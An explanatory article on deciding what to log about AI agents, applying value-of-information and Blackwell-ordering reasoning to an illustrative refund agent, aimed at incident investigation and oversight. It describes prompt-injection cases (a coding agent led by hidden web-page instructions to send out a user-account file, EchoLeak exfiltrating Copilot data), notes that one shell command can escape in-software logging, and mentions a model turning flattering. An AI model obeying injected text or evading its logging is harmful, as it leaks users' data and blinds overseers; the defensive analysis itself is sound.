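# Deciding what to log about AI agents with value of information reasoning

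## What an agent log contains and why it must be chosen in advance

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as browsers, databases or code. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchases. Whoever runs an agent has to decide what information about its work to store in its log. People read logs to find out what an agent did, especially after it has done something harmful, but the operator has to choose the contents beforehand because information that wasn't recorded can seldom be recovered later. Logging is therefore a decision under uncertainty. Decision theory's standard measure for such cases is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a piece of information before making it. Applying this measure to agents requires some idea of what can be recorded.

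### One run of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model cannot look up an order or send a payment. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrounding layer of tools, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops that turns a model that keeps no state between calls into a system that can work through a long task. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent more simply into the model, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that carries prompts and results between them. Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, required products to make at least three tool calls on their own from a general description of the task, among other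 criteria.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for software monitoring data, describes a very small run in *LLM call examples*. A user asks about the weather in Paris, and the application sends the question to the model. The model returns a request to call a weather tool with "Paris" as the argument. This request is only text, and the tool has not run yet. The application reads the request, runs the tool, adds the result (rainy, 57°F) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes the answer. In longer tasks, the cycle of tool request and result repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

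A trace is all the records of one such run, linked in order. Consider an invented online shop whose agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year (the shop and its figures are illustrative). The trace of one request might look like this:

| Step | What happens | What a record of the step could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's request reaches the agent, together with the shop's standing instructions | Both texts, an identifier for the conversation |
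| Model call | The model's output asks for an order lookup | Model name, settings, amount of text processed |
| Tool call | The software queries the order database | Order number sent, order details returned |
| Model call | The model's output asks for the refund policy page | The output, including any written reasoning |
| Tool call | The software fetches the page | Address of the page, its text |
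| Model call | The model's output asks for a refund payment | The output, including any written reasoning |
| Tool call | The payment system pays the refund | Amount, account, the permission that allowed the payment |
| Model call | The model writes a reply to the customer | The reply |

The shop's software configuration determines how much of the right-hand column ends up in the log, and the usual defaults leave most of it out. For an agent run, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's name and version, the model, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), and counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. For a single tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend the tool's name and an identifier for the call, and require an error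 type if the call failed. The tool's inputs and outputs are opt-in. So are the standing instructions and the messages to and from the model, on the grounds that such content is often large and sensitive. If a shop installed standard logging and changed nothing, its log could show that the agent had called the payment tool without an error, but it would not contain the amount or the recipient. Both documents are still marked as in development, so the defaults may change.

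The links between records matter too. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account, describes three attempts at logging at one company. At first, the agents printed output to a server log that many engineers did not know how to find. Next, each run posted its configuration, the tools it had used and a link to that log in a chat channel, but answering basic questions still required searching. Only the third version, which displayed each step of a run in a linked trace, made debugging straightforward. Much of that debugging concerned agents that had worked as built. Users reported a "bug", but the cause was often an ambiguous prompt that had led the agent to use a tool poorly.

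### Kinds of record

A signal is a kind of information about an agent that an operator could record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, gives the fullest classification of signals. It sorts logging methods by where the records come from, what they contain, and how the method captures them.

Records can cover a whole run, tying many events to the same task, or a single call to a model or tool. They can also cover messages between agents or between parts of a system. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods document local activity well but document these messages less consistently. Suppose the refund agent passed disputed requests to a second agent that checks for fraud. Even full records of each agent's work would leave a gap unless some record linked the request the first agent sent to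 the one the second received.

For the contents, the survey uses five categories with fairly strict entry conditions:

- **Context** covers the agents taking part, their relations and their changing state. A fixed identifier alone does not qualify.
- **Inputs and results** means the actual content, such as prompts and responses or the arguments and results of a tool. A timestamp and a success code do not qualify.
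- **Runtime data** covers quantities such as delay, token use and cost.
- **Reasoning** means plans or rationales that the agent's output states explicitly.
- **Permissions** are the access rights and limits that determined whether an action was allowed.

Logging methods record reasoning and permissions less often than inputs and results. Wang and colleagues base this on a comparison of 16 logging studies, so it describes what researchers have built and provides little direct evidence about commercial practice. Their explanation is still convincing. The input to a payment tool already passes through the agent's software, so saving it takes little extra work. But the refund limit in force at that moment may be stored in a separate access system, and someone has to write code to attach it to the payment.

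There is less evidence on commercial products, and it concerns what users can see. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products in their index provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and 6 show summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces. Another 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a usage limit. The index draws on public information, and some developers may well keep much fuller logs privately.

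### Capture inside the software and at its boundary

Most methods in the survey capture records inside the agent's own software, where the control loop already handles every prompt and tool call. The records can therefore link each call to its task. But if an agent runs a script, the software may record only that the "execute script" call succeeded, not what the script did. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of logging, which also needs reworking whenever the agent framework changes.

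AgentSight monitors an agent from outside. It uses an operating system kernel facility to observe two streams: the text passing between agent and model, which it reads where the encryption library handles it unencrypted, and system events such as starting a program, opening a file or making a network connection. It then matches the streams by checking whether a program descends from the agent's own process, whether an event followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names or commands in the response reappear in the event.

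In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a project whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole chain in 521 events, which it merged into 37. It slowed three programming workloads by an average of 2.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%, in three runs per workload on one server. This small trial suggests that speed is not the main objection to boundary capture.

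The main objection to logging from outside the agent's software is that a network connection isn't labelled with the customer request behind it, so something has to match the two. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine logging from inside and outside. The refund agent acts through a small set of known tools, so logging inside the software would cover most of its work. A gateway in front of the payment system, another boundary in the survey, would still record each payment if the agent's own logging failed.

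### Detail and evidence

A log with more records may still not answer an investigator's question. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. In one run, the agent read a bill that contained an account number, sent money to that account, and cited its source as "in-3". The tool log shows that the bill contained the number, but not that "in-3" meant the bill. To establish that, an investigator needs a short table linking the agent's labels to the stored records.

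Yun and colleagues gave 64 such cases to two language models acting as investigators, with and without the table. Without it, Sonnet, one of the two models, found every place where the relevant value occurred. But 28 of the cases depended on the missing link, and in 26 of these Sonnet named a cited source that the evidence could not establish. Twenty-two of those 26 answers were right, so anyone grading by correctness alone would have rated this log nearly adequate, even though most of the findings were correct guesses. Adding the table, which contained no document text, increased the number of properly supported answers from both models. Human investigators might have admitted more often that they didn't know, but they could not have recovered the link without the table either.

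Wang and colleagues also conclude from the literature that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question, and can't be judged from a trace's size or number of fields alone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, count an agent's written reasoning among the most useful records for finding causes, but warn that it does not always reflect the process that produced an action.

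### Alarms and investigations

Logs can be used to raise an alarm during a run or to investigate it afterwards, and the two purposes call for different records. Wang and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection, which means checking whether something abnormal is happening, from failure diagnosis, which means looking for the step or agent responsible for a known failure.

A second AgentSight test shows the difference. A research agent kept calling a web search tool with wrong arguments and getting the same error. Unusual resource use was enough to flag the run, but finding the reason required the content of the failing command and the error. Similarly, the shop could set an alarm on the number of refunds per hour without storing any customer messages, but the alarm would not show why refunds had jumped. An alarm system can also discard a record as soon as it has read it, while an investigator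 needs the record to still exist days or months later.

### Why the choice is hard

Investigations begin with an incident, an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly leads to harm. The OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues quote, covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or legal duties, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A refund paid to a fraudster is a minor example of harm to property.

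Such events are rare in an agent that works reasonably well. Most of the shop's 100,000 traces a year will describe refunds that nobody questions, but the shop pays to record them all because it cannot tell in advance which few will matter.

An organisation choosing what to log also does not know what it will later need to look for. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with full access to its own system, the company could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. Outsiders have less information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Working from public facts, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished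 them and complied anyway. They say it would help to have logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the change history of Copilot's defences. There is also little past experience to draw on, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent.

No later spending can recover a record that the agent's software never made, and running the task again is a poor substitute. The web page may have changed, and the provider may have replaced the model. Yun and colleagues note that even with randomness set to zero, a hosted model is not guaranteed to produce the same output again. Repeating a payment also moves real money. Some information survives elsewhere. The payment provider will have its own record of a refund, and the shop's deployment history may show which software version was running. But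 the exact text of a page that the agent read may exist nowhere else, and the shop should consider that difference when it decides what to store.

Recording everything would avoid the problem, and Ezell and colleagues come close to recommending it. They want developers to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component by default, within limits of cost and privacy. OpenTelemetry stores none of this content by default. Both defaults have sound reasons behind them, but neither comes from an estimate made for a particular agent. According to Wang and colleagues, the open problem is to find the least evidence that is sufficient for a given purpose.

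### Five candidate signals for the refund agent

The shop has five signals under consideration.

| Signal | What it would hold for one refund request | OpenTelemetry's default |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | Order number looked up, order details returned, amount and account sent to the payment system | Off, opt-in |
| Copies of retrieved pages | Full text of the policy or parcel-tracking page as the agent read it | Off, opt-in as part of a tool's result |
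| Software version and settings | Versions of agent and model, temperature, standing instructions | Mostly on; instructions opt-in |
| Permissions | Tools open to the agent, refund limit in force | No field in the records of runs or tool calls |
| Written reasoning | The model's text on why the request qualifies or fails | Off, opt-in where it forms part of the model's messages |

A retrieved page is technically a tool output, but it gets its own row because the shop could store only the page's address, and the text takes up far more space than anything else in the table except perhaps the reasoning. The signals also differ in which causes of failure they can reveal, and the shop can test this by making the agent fail on purpose. Each of the five signals can be logged or left out, so the shop has 32 possible logs to choose from before the first request arrives.

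## Calculating what one recorded signal is worth

A record is valuable to the shop only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose the refund agent has paid a large sum to a fraudster, and an engineer must decide which part of the system to repair. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer explained how to value information for such decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The method compares the expected loss if the engineer chooses without the record with the expected loss if the engineer reads it first. The shop can calculate both before anything has gone wrong.

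### The formulas

The calculation starts from a list of possible causes and a probability for each. These probabilities are called the prior, because they describe what the engineer believes before seeing the record. It also needs a list of actions, and a loss for each combination of action and cause. Write *c* for a cause, *P(c)* for its prior probability, *a* for an action, and *L(a, c)* for the loss from taking action *a* when the true cause is *c*. With nothing else to go on, the engineer should choose the action with the lowest average loss:

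Loss with no record = min over *a* of [ Σ *P(c)* × *L(a, c)* ]

Here Σ means adding up over all the causes. An engineer who somehow learned the true cause first would pick the best action for each one:

Loss with perfect information = Σ *P(c)* × [ min over *a* of *L(a, c)* ]

The first figure minus the second is the value of perfect information.

Real records are imperfect. What matters about a record is *P(s | c)*, the chance that it shows result *s* when the cause is *c*. Bayes' rule turns these chances into updated beliefs about the cause: *P(c | s)* = *P(c)* × *P(s | c)* / *P(s)*, where *P(s)* is the overall chance of seeing result *s*. The engineer then chooses the best action for each result, and the shop averages over the results:

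Loss with the record = Σ over *s* of *P(s)* × min over *a* of [ Σ *P(c | s)* × *L(a, c)* ]

The value of the signal is the loss without the record minus the loss with it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives the same formula in terms of gains. In its example, two states are equally likely and a correct guess scores 1. A signal that is right with probability *q* is then worth *q* − ½, so a signal that is right 75% of the time is worth 0.25, half the value of one that is always right.

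### One record for the refund agent

Suppose the bad refund happened either because the agent obeyed text injected into a web page (probability 0.4) or because it misread one of the shop's own instructions (probability 0.6). The shop can either fix how the agent handles web pages or rewrite the instruction. Choosing the wrong repair costs $200,000, and choosing the right one adds no loss. All figures for the shop are illustrative.

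Without a record, the shop should rewrite the instruction. That choice will be wrong 40% of the time, for an expected loss of $80,000. Repairing the page handling instead would have an expected loss of $120,000.

Now suppose the shop has a record that flags 90% of injections but also flags 20% of misread instructions. The table splits the expected loss of each repair by what the record shows. For example, the top left figure is 0.4 × 0.9 × $200,000, because rewriting the instruction is the wrong repair after an injection.

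| Repair | Part of loss when the record flags injection | Part of loss when it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instruction | $72,000 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| Repair page handling | $24,000 | $96,000 | $120,000 |
| Best repair for each result | $24,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 |

The record shows a flag in 48% of incidents. A flag raises the probability of injection from 40% to 75%, and its absence lowers the probability to about 8%. The engineer should therefore repair the page handling after a flag and rewrite the instruction otherwise. This cuts the expected loss to $32,000, so the record is worth $48,000 per incident.

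To get a yearly figure, the shop multiplies by the incident rate, which it has to estimate separately. At one incident every five years, the record is worth $9,600 a year, or just under 10 cents for each of the 100,000 requests. Perfect information would be worth $80,000 per incident, or $16,000 a year, and no record used only to guide this choice of repair can be worth more than that. *The Value of Information and Control*, part of an AI textbook, uses the same cap to value sensors. In one of its examples, someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella can expect a score of 77 with an ordinary forecast and 91 when the weather is known for certain, so a better forecast can add at most 14 points.

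The record can be worth much less if the shop is able to make both repairs. If making both always fixed the problem but cost an extra $30,000, the shop would do that whenever it had no record, for an expected loss of $30,000. With the record, it would make both repairs after a flag and only rewrite the instruction otherwise, for an expected loss of $22,400. The record would then be worth $7,600 per incident. Leaving out a sensible action can exaggerate a record's value as much as getting a probability wrong. The calculations below assume the shop can make only one repair.

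### When a record is worth nothing

A record has no value for a decision if the best action is the same whatever the record shows, even if the record is informative. Suppose a weaker record flags 50% of injections and 40% of misread instructions. A flag raises the probability of injection from 40% to about 45%. A misread instruction is still the more likely cause, so the engineer rewrites the instruction with or without the flag.

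In the two-cause example there is a shortcut. If *h* is the share of injections that a record flags and *f* is the share of misread instructions that it flags, acting on the flag saves $80,000 × *h* and costs $120,000 × *f*. The record has a positive value only if *h* is more than 1.5 times *f*. (This assumes that flags are commoner among injections. If they were rarer, the engineer would read the flag the other way round.)

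The value also depends on how sure the shop already is of the cause. The stronger record, with its 90% and 20%, is worth most when the two causes are equally likely, at $70,000 per incident. If injection has a prior probability below about 18%, a misread instruction is still the more likely cause even after a flag. Above about 89%, injection is still more likely even without one. In either case the record wouldn't change the choice between these repairs, so it is worth nothing for that decision.

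Extra detail can have no value for the same reason. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* sets an exercise with two equally likely states and a signal that is right three times in four. A second, independent reading of the signal is worth nothing in this exercise. If the readings agree, the best action is the same as after the first reading alone. If they disagree, the odds return to even, and that action is still as good as any other. The second reading could be useful for a different decision, and the value of several signals together has to be calculated separately.

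A record is also worthless if nobody reads it. The formula assumes that the engineer sees the result before choosing. If the engineer looks at the record in only half of all incidents, for reasons unrelated to the cause, its value falls to $24,000. The value is zero if nobody knows where the log is, or if the record turns up after the shop has made the repair and can no longer change it. At one company, for example, many engineers didn't know how to find the server log. Before paying for more storage, an operator should probably check who will open the log and when.

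### Ranking records for every decision at once

All these values depend on a particular decision. A shop that does not yet know what decisions it will face might want to know whether one record is better than another for every purpose. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when this is true.

His answer uses the idea of garbling. One source of information is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other by deleting detail or adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the true state. A summary written from the stored copy of a web page is a garbling of that copy. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern statement of the theorem, in which three conditions are equivalent:

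1. The second source is a garbling of the first.
2. Any strategy that is possible with the second source is also possible with the first.
3. Every decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule does at least as well with the first source, whatever the prior and the losses.

Anyone who has the full page can write the summary and then act on it, so having the page can't leave them worse off than having the summary. Conversely, if one source can't be used to produce a second, the second is better for some decision. The lecture notes prove this converse geometrically. The strategies possible with the first source form a convex set, meaning a shape with no dents. If the second source allows a strategy outside that set, a flat surface can separate the strategy from the set, and the surface's slope gives the payoffs of a decision for which the second source is better.

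Blackwell proved in a 1951 paper that a garbled version of a source is always worse than the original, but he proved the converse only for two possible states. Other statisticians extended the converse to sources with finitely many results, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

The theorem is most useful when one record contains another. The shop can make a summary from a full page later, but it cannot rebuild the page from the summary, so only cost or privacy could justify storing just the summary. For most other pairs the theorem gives no ranking. For example, it does not rank the record that flags 90% of injections and 20% of misread instructions against one that flags only 50% of injections but never flags a misread instruction.

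| Prior probability of injection | Value per incident of the 90% and 20% record | Value per incident of the 50% and 0% record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $48,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.2 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

Catching most injections matters more when they are fairly common, while false flags do more damage when they are rare. Blackwell's 1951 paper contains a simple test for comparing yes-or-no signals when there are two possible states. The test starts from even odds and uses the two probabilities that each signal can lead to. One signal outranks another only if its lower probability is at least as low and its higher probability is at least as high. Here, the first record moves the probability of injection to about 11% or 82%, and the second moves it to about 33% or 100%. Neither record outranks the other, because the first has the lower low probability and the second has the higher high one.

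Rankings become more fragile with three or more causes. Blackwell gave an example with three states in which an arbitrarily small change to one signal's probabilities means it no longer ranks above another. Real incidents usually have more than two candidate causes, so the shop shouldn't expect a universal ranking of its five signals. Measuring how much information each signal contains won't produce one either, since *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that the amount of information alone does not determine which source is better. In most cases the shop has to compare the signals for particular decisions.

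### Alarms, repairs and responsibility

An operator may use the same record to stop harm early, choose a repair, and determine who was responsible. Each is a separate decision with its own prior, actions and losses, so the $48,000 is the record's value only for choosing a repair.

For an alarm during a run, the choice is whether to pause the agent or let it continue. The prior probability of an incident is much lower here than in an investigation, where the engineer already knows that something went wrong. With 100,000 requests a year and one incident every five years, the chance that any given request is the bad one is 1 in 500,000. An alarm that went off wrongly on only 0.1% of ordinary requests would give about 500 false alarms for each real incident. If checking each one cost $10, the shop would spend $5,000 on false alarms per incident, and the alarm would have to prevent more than $5,000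 of harm per incident on average to be worth using. Only harm that a pause can still prevent counts toward that total, so an alarm that sounds after the payment has gone through may prevent very little.

False alarms also use up attention. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), which describes software to help people supervise teams of agents, reports that unwanted alerts were a problem in both settings it covers. Too many alerts can overwhelm the person watching or distract them from more important work, even if each alert is useful. The paper also says that an alert may be worth repeating if the fact is crucial to an upcoming decision and the person seems to have forgotten it. The standard formula leaves this out because it assumes that the decision maker remembers everything and has time to think about it.

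Deciding who is responsible requires a third calculation. The possible actions might be to compensate the customer, claim money from a supplier, or dispute somebody else's claim. The uncertainty is about who did what, and it can remain after the technical cause is clear. For example, the engineer may know that injected text caused the payment but not whether the shop or a software supplier had switched off a filter. A record of permissions or software settings could then be more useful than a copy of the page.

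The standard of evidence can also differ. A correct guess, like those in Yun and colleagues' banking test, works as well as a proven finding for choosing a repair. An insurer or a court may reject the same guess because nobody can show how it follows from the records. A table linking the agent's source labels to stored documents might therefore strengthen a claim considerably while adding little to the choice of repair.

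The shop stores the record only once, so it can add the values from different uses, provided the losses do not overlap. For example, if an alarm stops a payment, there is no money left to claim back, so counting both benefits in full would count the same loss twice.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision maker

The value in the formula is never negative, and the table for the refund agent shows why. Without the record, the engineer has to choose one row and accept both of its figures, but with it the engineer can choose the smaller figure in each column. The sum of the two column minimums can't exceed any row's total, and it equals a row's total only when that row has the smallest figure, or ties for it, in both columns.

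The philosopher I. J. Good published a general proof along these lines in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back through Raiffa and Schlaifer's book to earlier versions, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good was asking why people should use all the evidence they have. He treated that evidence as a kind of record and argued that consulting the record is itself an observation. A rational person should consult it if doing so takes almost no time or effort. The argument fits an agent's log well, except that reading thousands of lines takes time, and the shop has to subtract the cost of that time from the log's value.

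Good's proof applies only if the decision maker updates beliefs correctly, chooses the action with the best expected result, and is free to ignore the record. The observation must also not change the situation the decision is about.

The proof also assumes one definite probability for each cause, but the shop might only be willing to put the chance of injection between 0.3 and 0.5. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to decision makers with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines a one-off decision by someone who judges each option by its worst expected result across the range of probabilities. For that person, free information can have a negative value if they cannot choose to act the same way whatever it shows. This is a limited concern for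 the refund agent, because the stronger record is worth $26,000 at one end of the range and $70,000 at the other, and the engineer can ignore a flag.

### When other people react

Free information can hurt when someone else changes their behavior because of it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product. In a simple example, the price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing.

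If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16. Now suppose the second firm sees the first firm's choice before making its own, and the first firm knows this. The first firm produces 6, and the second firm's best reply is 3, so the price falls to 3. The first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without the information. The second firm would like to ignore what it saw and produce 4 anyway, but the first firm can count on it not to, because once the first firm has committed to 6, producing 4 would earn the second firm only 8.

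The second firm is harmed only because the first firm knows it is watching. If the second firm could watch in secret, the first firm would still produce 4, and the second would earn its usual 16. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a related case in which one player can buy information cheaply, so the other plays a safer strategy more often and the informed player ends up worse off.

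For the shop, the people most likely to react are those in a dispute with it. The record of the refund agent's runs is worth $9,600 a year for choosing repairs. Suppose customers' lawyers learned of the record and their demands for it raised the shop's expected settlements by $12,000 a year. The shop would then be $2,400 a year better off without the record, even if storage were free. But customers would gain the extra settlements, so a record that is bad for the shop can still be good overall.

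In insurance, the loss need not be anyone else's gain. People can share a risk only while they are uncertain who will be harmed. *The Two Faces of Information* shows that public information helps people protect themselves but also weakens insurance markets, and that costless, precise information can be socially undesirable when the second effect is stronger. The problem arises when information becomes public before people agree on cover, so a log that stays private until after an incident should mostly avoid it.

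### When the reader misuses a record

A record can do harm if the person reading it draws the wrong conclusion, even if nobody else reacts. Xu (2026) gives a driving example in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*. A car can stay in its lane or move left. A truck in the next lane may brake, and it hides another vehicle that may be about to cut in. Staying in lane has a loss of 0. Moving left gains 1 if the truck brakes and the hidden vehicle does not cut in, and loses 1 otherwise.

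The truck brakes 10% of the time. The hidden vehicle cuts in 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes, because the truck is often braking for that vehicle. A driver who can't see the truck should stay in lane, with an expected loss of 0. A driver who sees the truck brake but still puts the chance of a hidden vehicle cutting in at 15% will expect to gain by moving left. The move is actually more likely to end badly than well, and it raises the driver's overall expected loss from 0 to 0.02. A driver who understood that braking raises the chance to 60% would have stayed in lane.

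The refund shop could make a similar mistake with the weaker record, which flags 50% of injections and 40% of misread instructions. Used correctly, the record is worth nothing, because a flag should not change the repair. But an engineer who sees a warning about injected text may well take it as proof and repair the page handling. If the engineer does this after every flag, the expected loss rises from $80,000 to $88,000 per incident, so the record is worth −$8,000. Writing down in advance which results are strong enough to change the repair would remove most of this risk at little cost.

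## Finding out which records reveal which failures

The $48,000 value of the refund agent's record is calculated by assuming that the record points to injection in 90% of failures caused by injection (the hit rate) and in 20% of failures caused by misread instructions (the false alarm rate). An operator can begin to estimate such rates by working out which records each cause would affect. Measuring them takes an experiment in which testers make the agent fail on purpose and check whether an investigator can find the cause.

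### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups, following methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
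- **Contextual factors** vary with the task. Instructions may be ambiguous, a tool may be unavailable or give the agent more access than it needs, and a web page may contain false or malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in the agent's observable behavior. The agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The label does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

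One of their examples resembles the refund shop. A customer support agent normally looks up a customer's order history, but it gives generic advice when the lookup service has reached its request limit. A refund agent in the same position might refund the same order twice. Its reply to the customer could look normal, but the lookup tool's error message would reveal the cause.

The groups overlap by design, because Ezell and colleagues see an incident as the end of a chain of causes. In an injection, the web page is a contextual factor, the weak filter that let its text through is a system factor, and the agent's failure to recognize the trick is a cognitive error. But the value formula requires mutually exclusive causes whose probabilities add up to 1. The shop can get such a list by defining each cause by the repair it requires. One cause might be "injected text that better page handling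 would have stopped", which is specific enough for an engineer to know what to fix, unlike "contextual factor".

Ezell and colleagues then match 18 kinds of information to the three groups, marking whether each kind helps to identify causes in a group or to reconstruct the incident. The entries closest to the shop's five signals are these:

| The shop's signal | Closest entries in the framework | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
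|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | Model responses and actions; external information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of retrieved pages | External information | No | Yes | No |
| Software version and settings | System configurations, mainly for reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions | Access requirements; actions that a tool allows | No | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning | Model reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |

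Counting the yeses is a poor way to rank the signals, because a record can be relevant to every group and still not help an engineer choose between two repairs. The input to the payment tool would show the same wrong amount whether the agent had obeyed injected text or misread an instruction, so its hit rate and false alarm rate would be equal and it would have no value for that choice. A copy of the page has only one yes, but it could separate the two causes well because it would show whether the page contained hidden instructions. It would mislead the engineer only if the page contained such instructions but the agent ignored them and made an unrelated mistake.

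Ezell and colleagues mark users' prompts as no help with cognitive errors, but an investigator can hardly tell that an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request. It seems safer to read each "no" as meaning that the record doesn't help by itself.

### What the public facts about EchoLeak left open

Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and could fill in two of the three groups from public facts. The contextual factor was a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered the request nor stopped confidential data from going to an outsider, although Microsoft had not published the design of those defenses. They could not identify the cognitive error, because the model may have missed the trick or recognized it and complied.

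Two of the records that Ezell and colleagues ask for, the email and Copilot's final output, would probably look the same under both explanations, so they would confirm the injection without showing why it worked. The model's written reasoning might separate the explanations, for example if it mentioned that the instructions came from a stranger. The change history of the defenses would help show whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

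Whether the missing reasoning mattered depends on the fix. If Microsoft could block the outgoing data equally well under either explanation, knowing which was true would not have changed that fix. The reasoning would be more useful to someone deciding how to train the next model.

### Scoring monitors by the attacks they can reveal

Security engineers have faced the same choice with conventional software. Thakore, Weaver and Sanders (2016), in *A Quantitative Methodology for Security Monitor Deployment*, developed a way to choose which monitors to switch on before a system goes live. A monitor is anything that collects information about the system, such as a firewall log. Their method uses two lists:

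1. For each monitor, the engineer lists the indicators that it can supply. An indicator is a single observation, such as "the number of failed logins exceeded a threshold".
2. For each attack, the engineer lists the smallest sets of indicators that would be enough to detect it.

An attack counts as detectable if the chosen monitors supply every indicator in at least one of the attack's sets. Coverage is the share of listed attacks that are detectable.

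Thakore and colleagues tried this on a web application with deliberate security holes. They carried out five attacks and collected logs from the remote login service, the firewall, the web server and the database, which yielded 25 indicators. They wrote the sets of indicators for each attack by hand, using the test attacks and published detection rules. Password guessing against the firewall machine showed up in both the remote login log and the firewall log, so when the budget didn't cover all four monitors, they could drop the firewall log and still detect all five attacks. Bypassing the login page was harder to detect, since every set for that attack needed at least two indicators. The database log could supply a complete set on its own, unlike the web server log.

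This method is more precise than the table by Ezell and colleagues because it deals with specific attacks and allows for evidence that only works in combination. But it assumes what Thakore and colleagues call perfect forensic ability, which means that an attack always produces its indicators and whoever reads them always detects it. The method also doesn't include a false alarm rate. If the shop assumed that its injection record flagged every injection and nothing else, the record would appear to be worth $80,000 per incident, the value of perfect information, instead of $48,000.

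Thakore and colleagues account for logs that an attacker might tamper with by giving each log a truthfulness score, from 0.3 for the remote login and firewall logs to 0.9 for the database log. The scores are expert judgments of degree, which the method explicitly does not treat as probabilities, so the shop could not use them in Bayes' rule. Coverage is still useful as a first filter. The shop can drop any record that supplies no evidence about any listed cause, but it needs to test the rest.

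### Staging failures

A staged failure is one that testers cause on purpose, so they know its true cause. The shop could run a copy of the refund agent that pays out no real money. In some runs, the testers would plant hidden instructions in a parcel-tracking page, and in others, they would give the agent an ambiguous refund rule. They would save every signal, which takes little storage for a few hundred test runs. They would then remove one signal at a time from the traces and ask an investigator who doesn't know the cause to identify it from what remains. Removing a signal from an otherwise full trace measures what it adds to the others, which testing the signal alone would not.

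Suppose the testers stage 50 injections and 50 misread instructions (illustrative figures again). If the record flags injection in 45 of the injections and 10 of the misread instructions, its hit rate is 90%, its false alarm rate is 20%, and its value is again $48,000 per incident. With so few cases, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about $15,000. Four-fifths of the variance comes from the false alarm rate, because a percentage point of false alarms costs more than a percentage point of hits saves, and because a rate of 20% is harder to estimate precisely than one of 90%. Extra test runs would therefore improve the estimate more if the testers used them to stage misread instructions.

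The shop can measure an alarm's false alarm rate on ordinary runs. It has 100,000 of those a year, and it needs many of them for a useful estimate. If 3,000 ordinary runs produced no false alarms, the shop could be about 95% confident only that the rate was below 0.1%, the rate that produced 500 false alarms per incident in the earlier example.

Nothing but the evidence must let the investigator recognize a staged case. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults injected into agent runs, removed injection markers and any field that would give away the answer. It also withheld the folder path of each trace, because the folders sorted the cases by type of fault. The shop could easily give away its own staged case by including the word "test" in the planted page's address.

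### Removing one kind of record at a time

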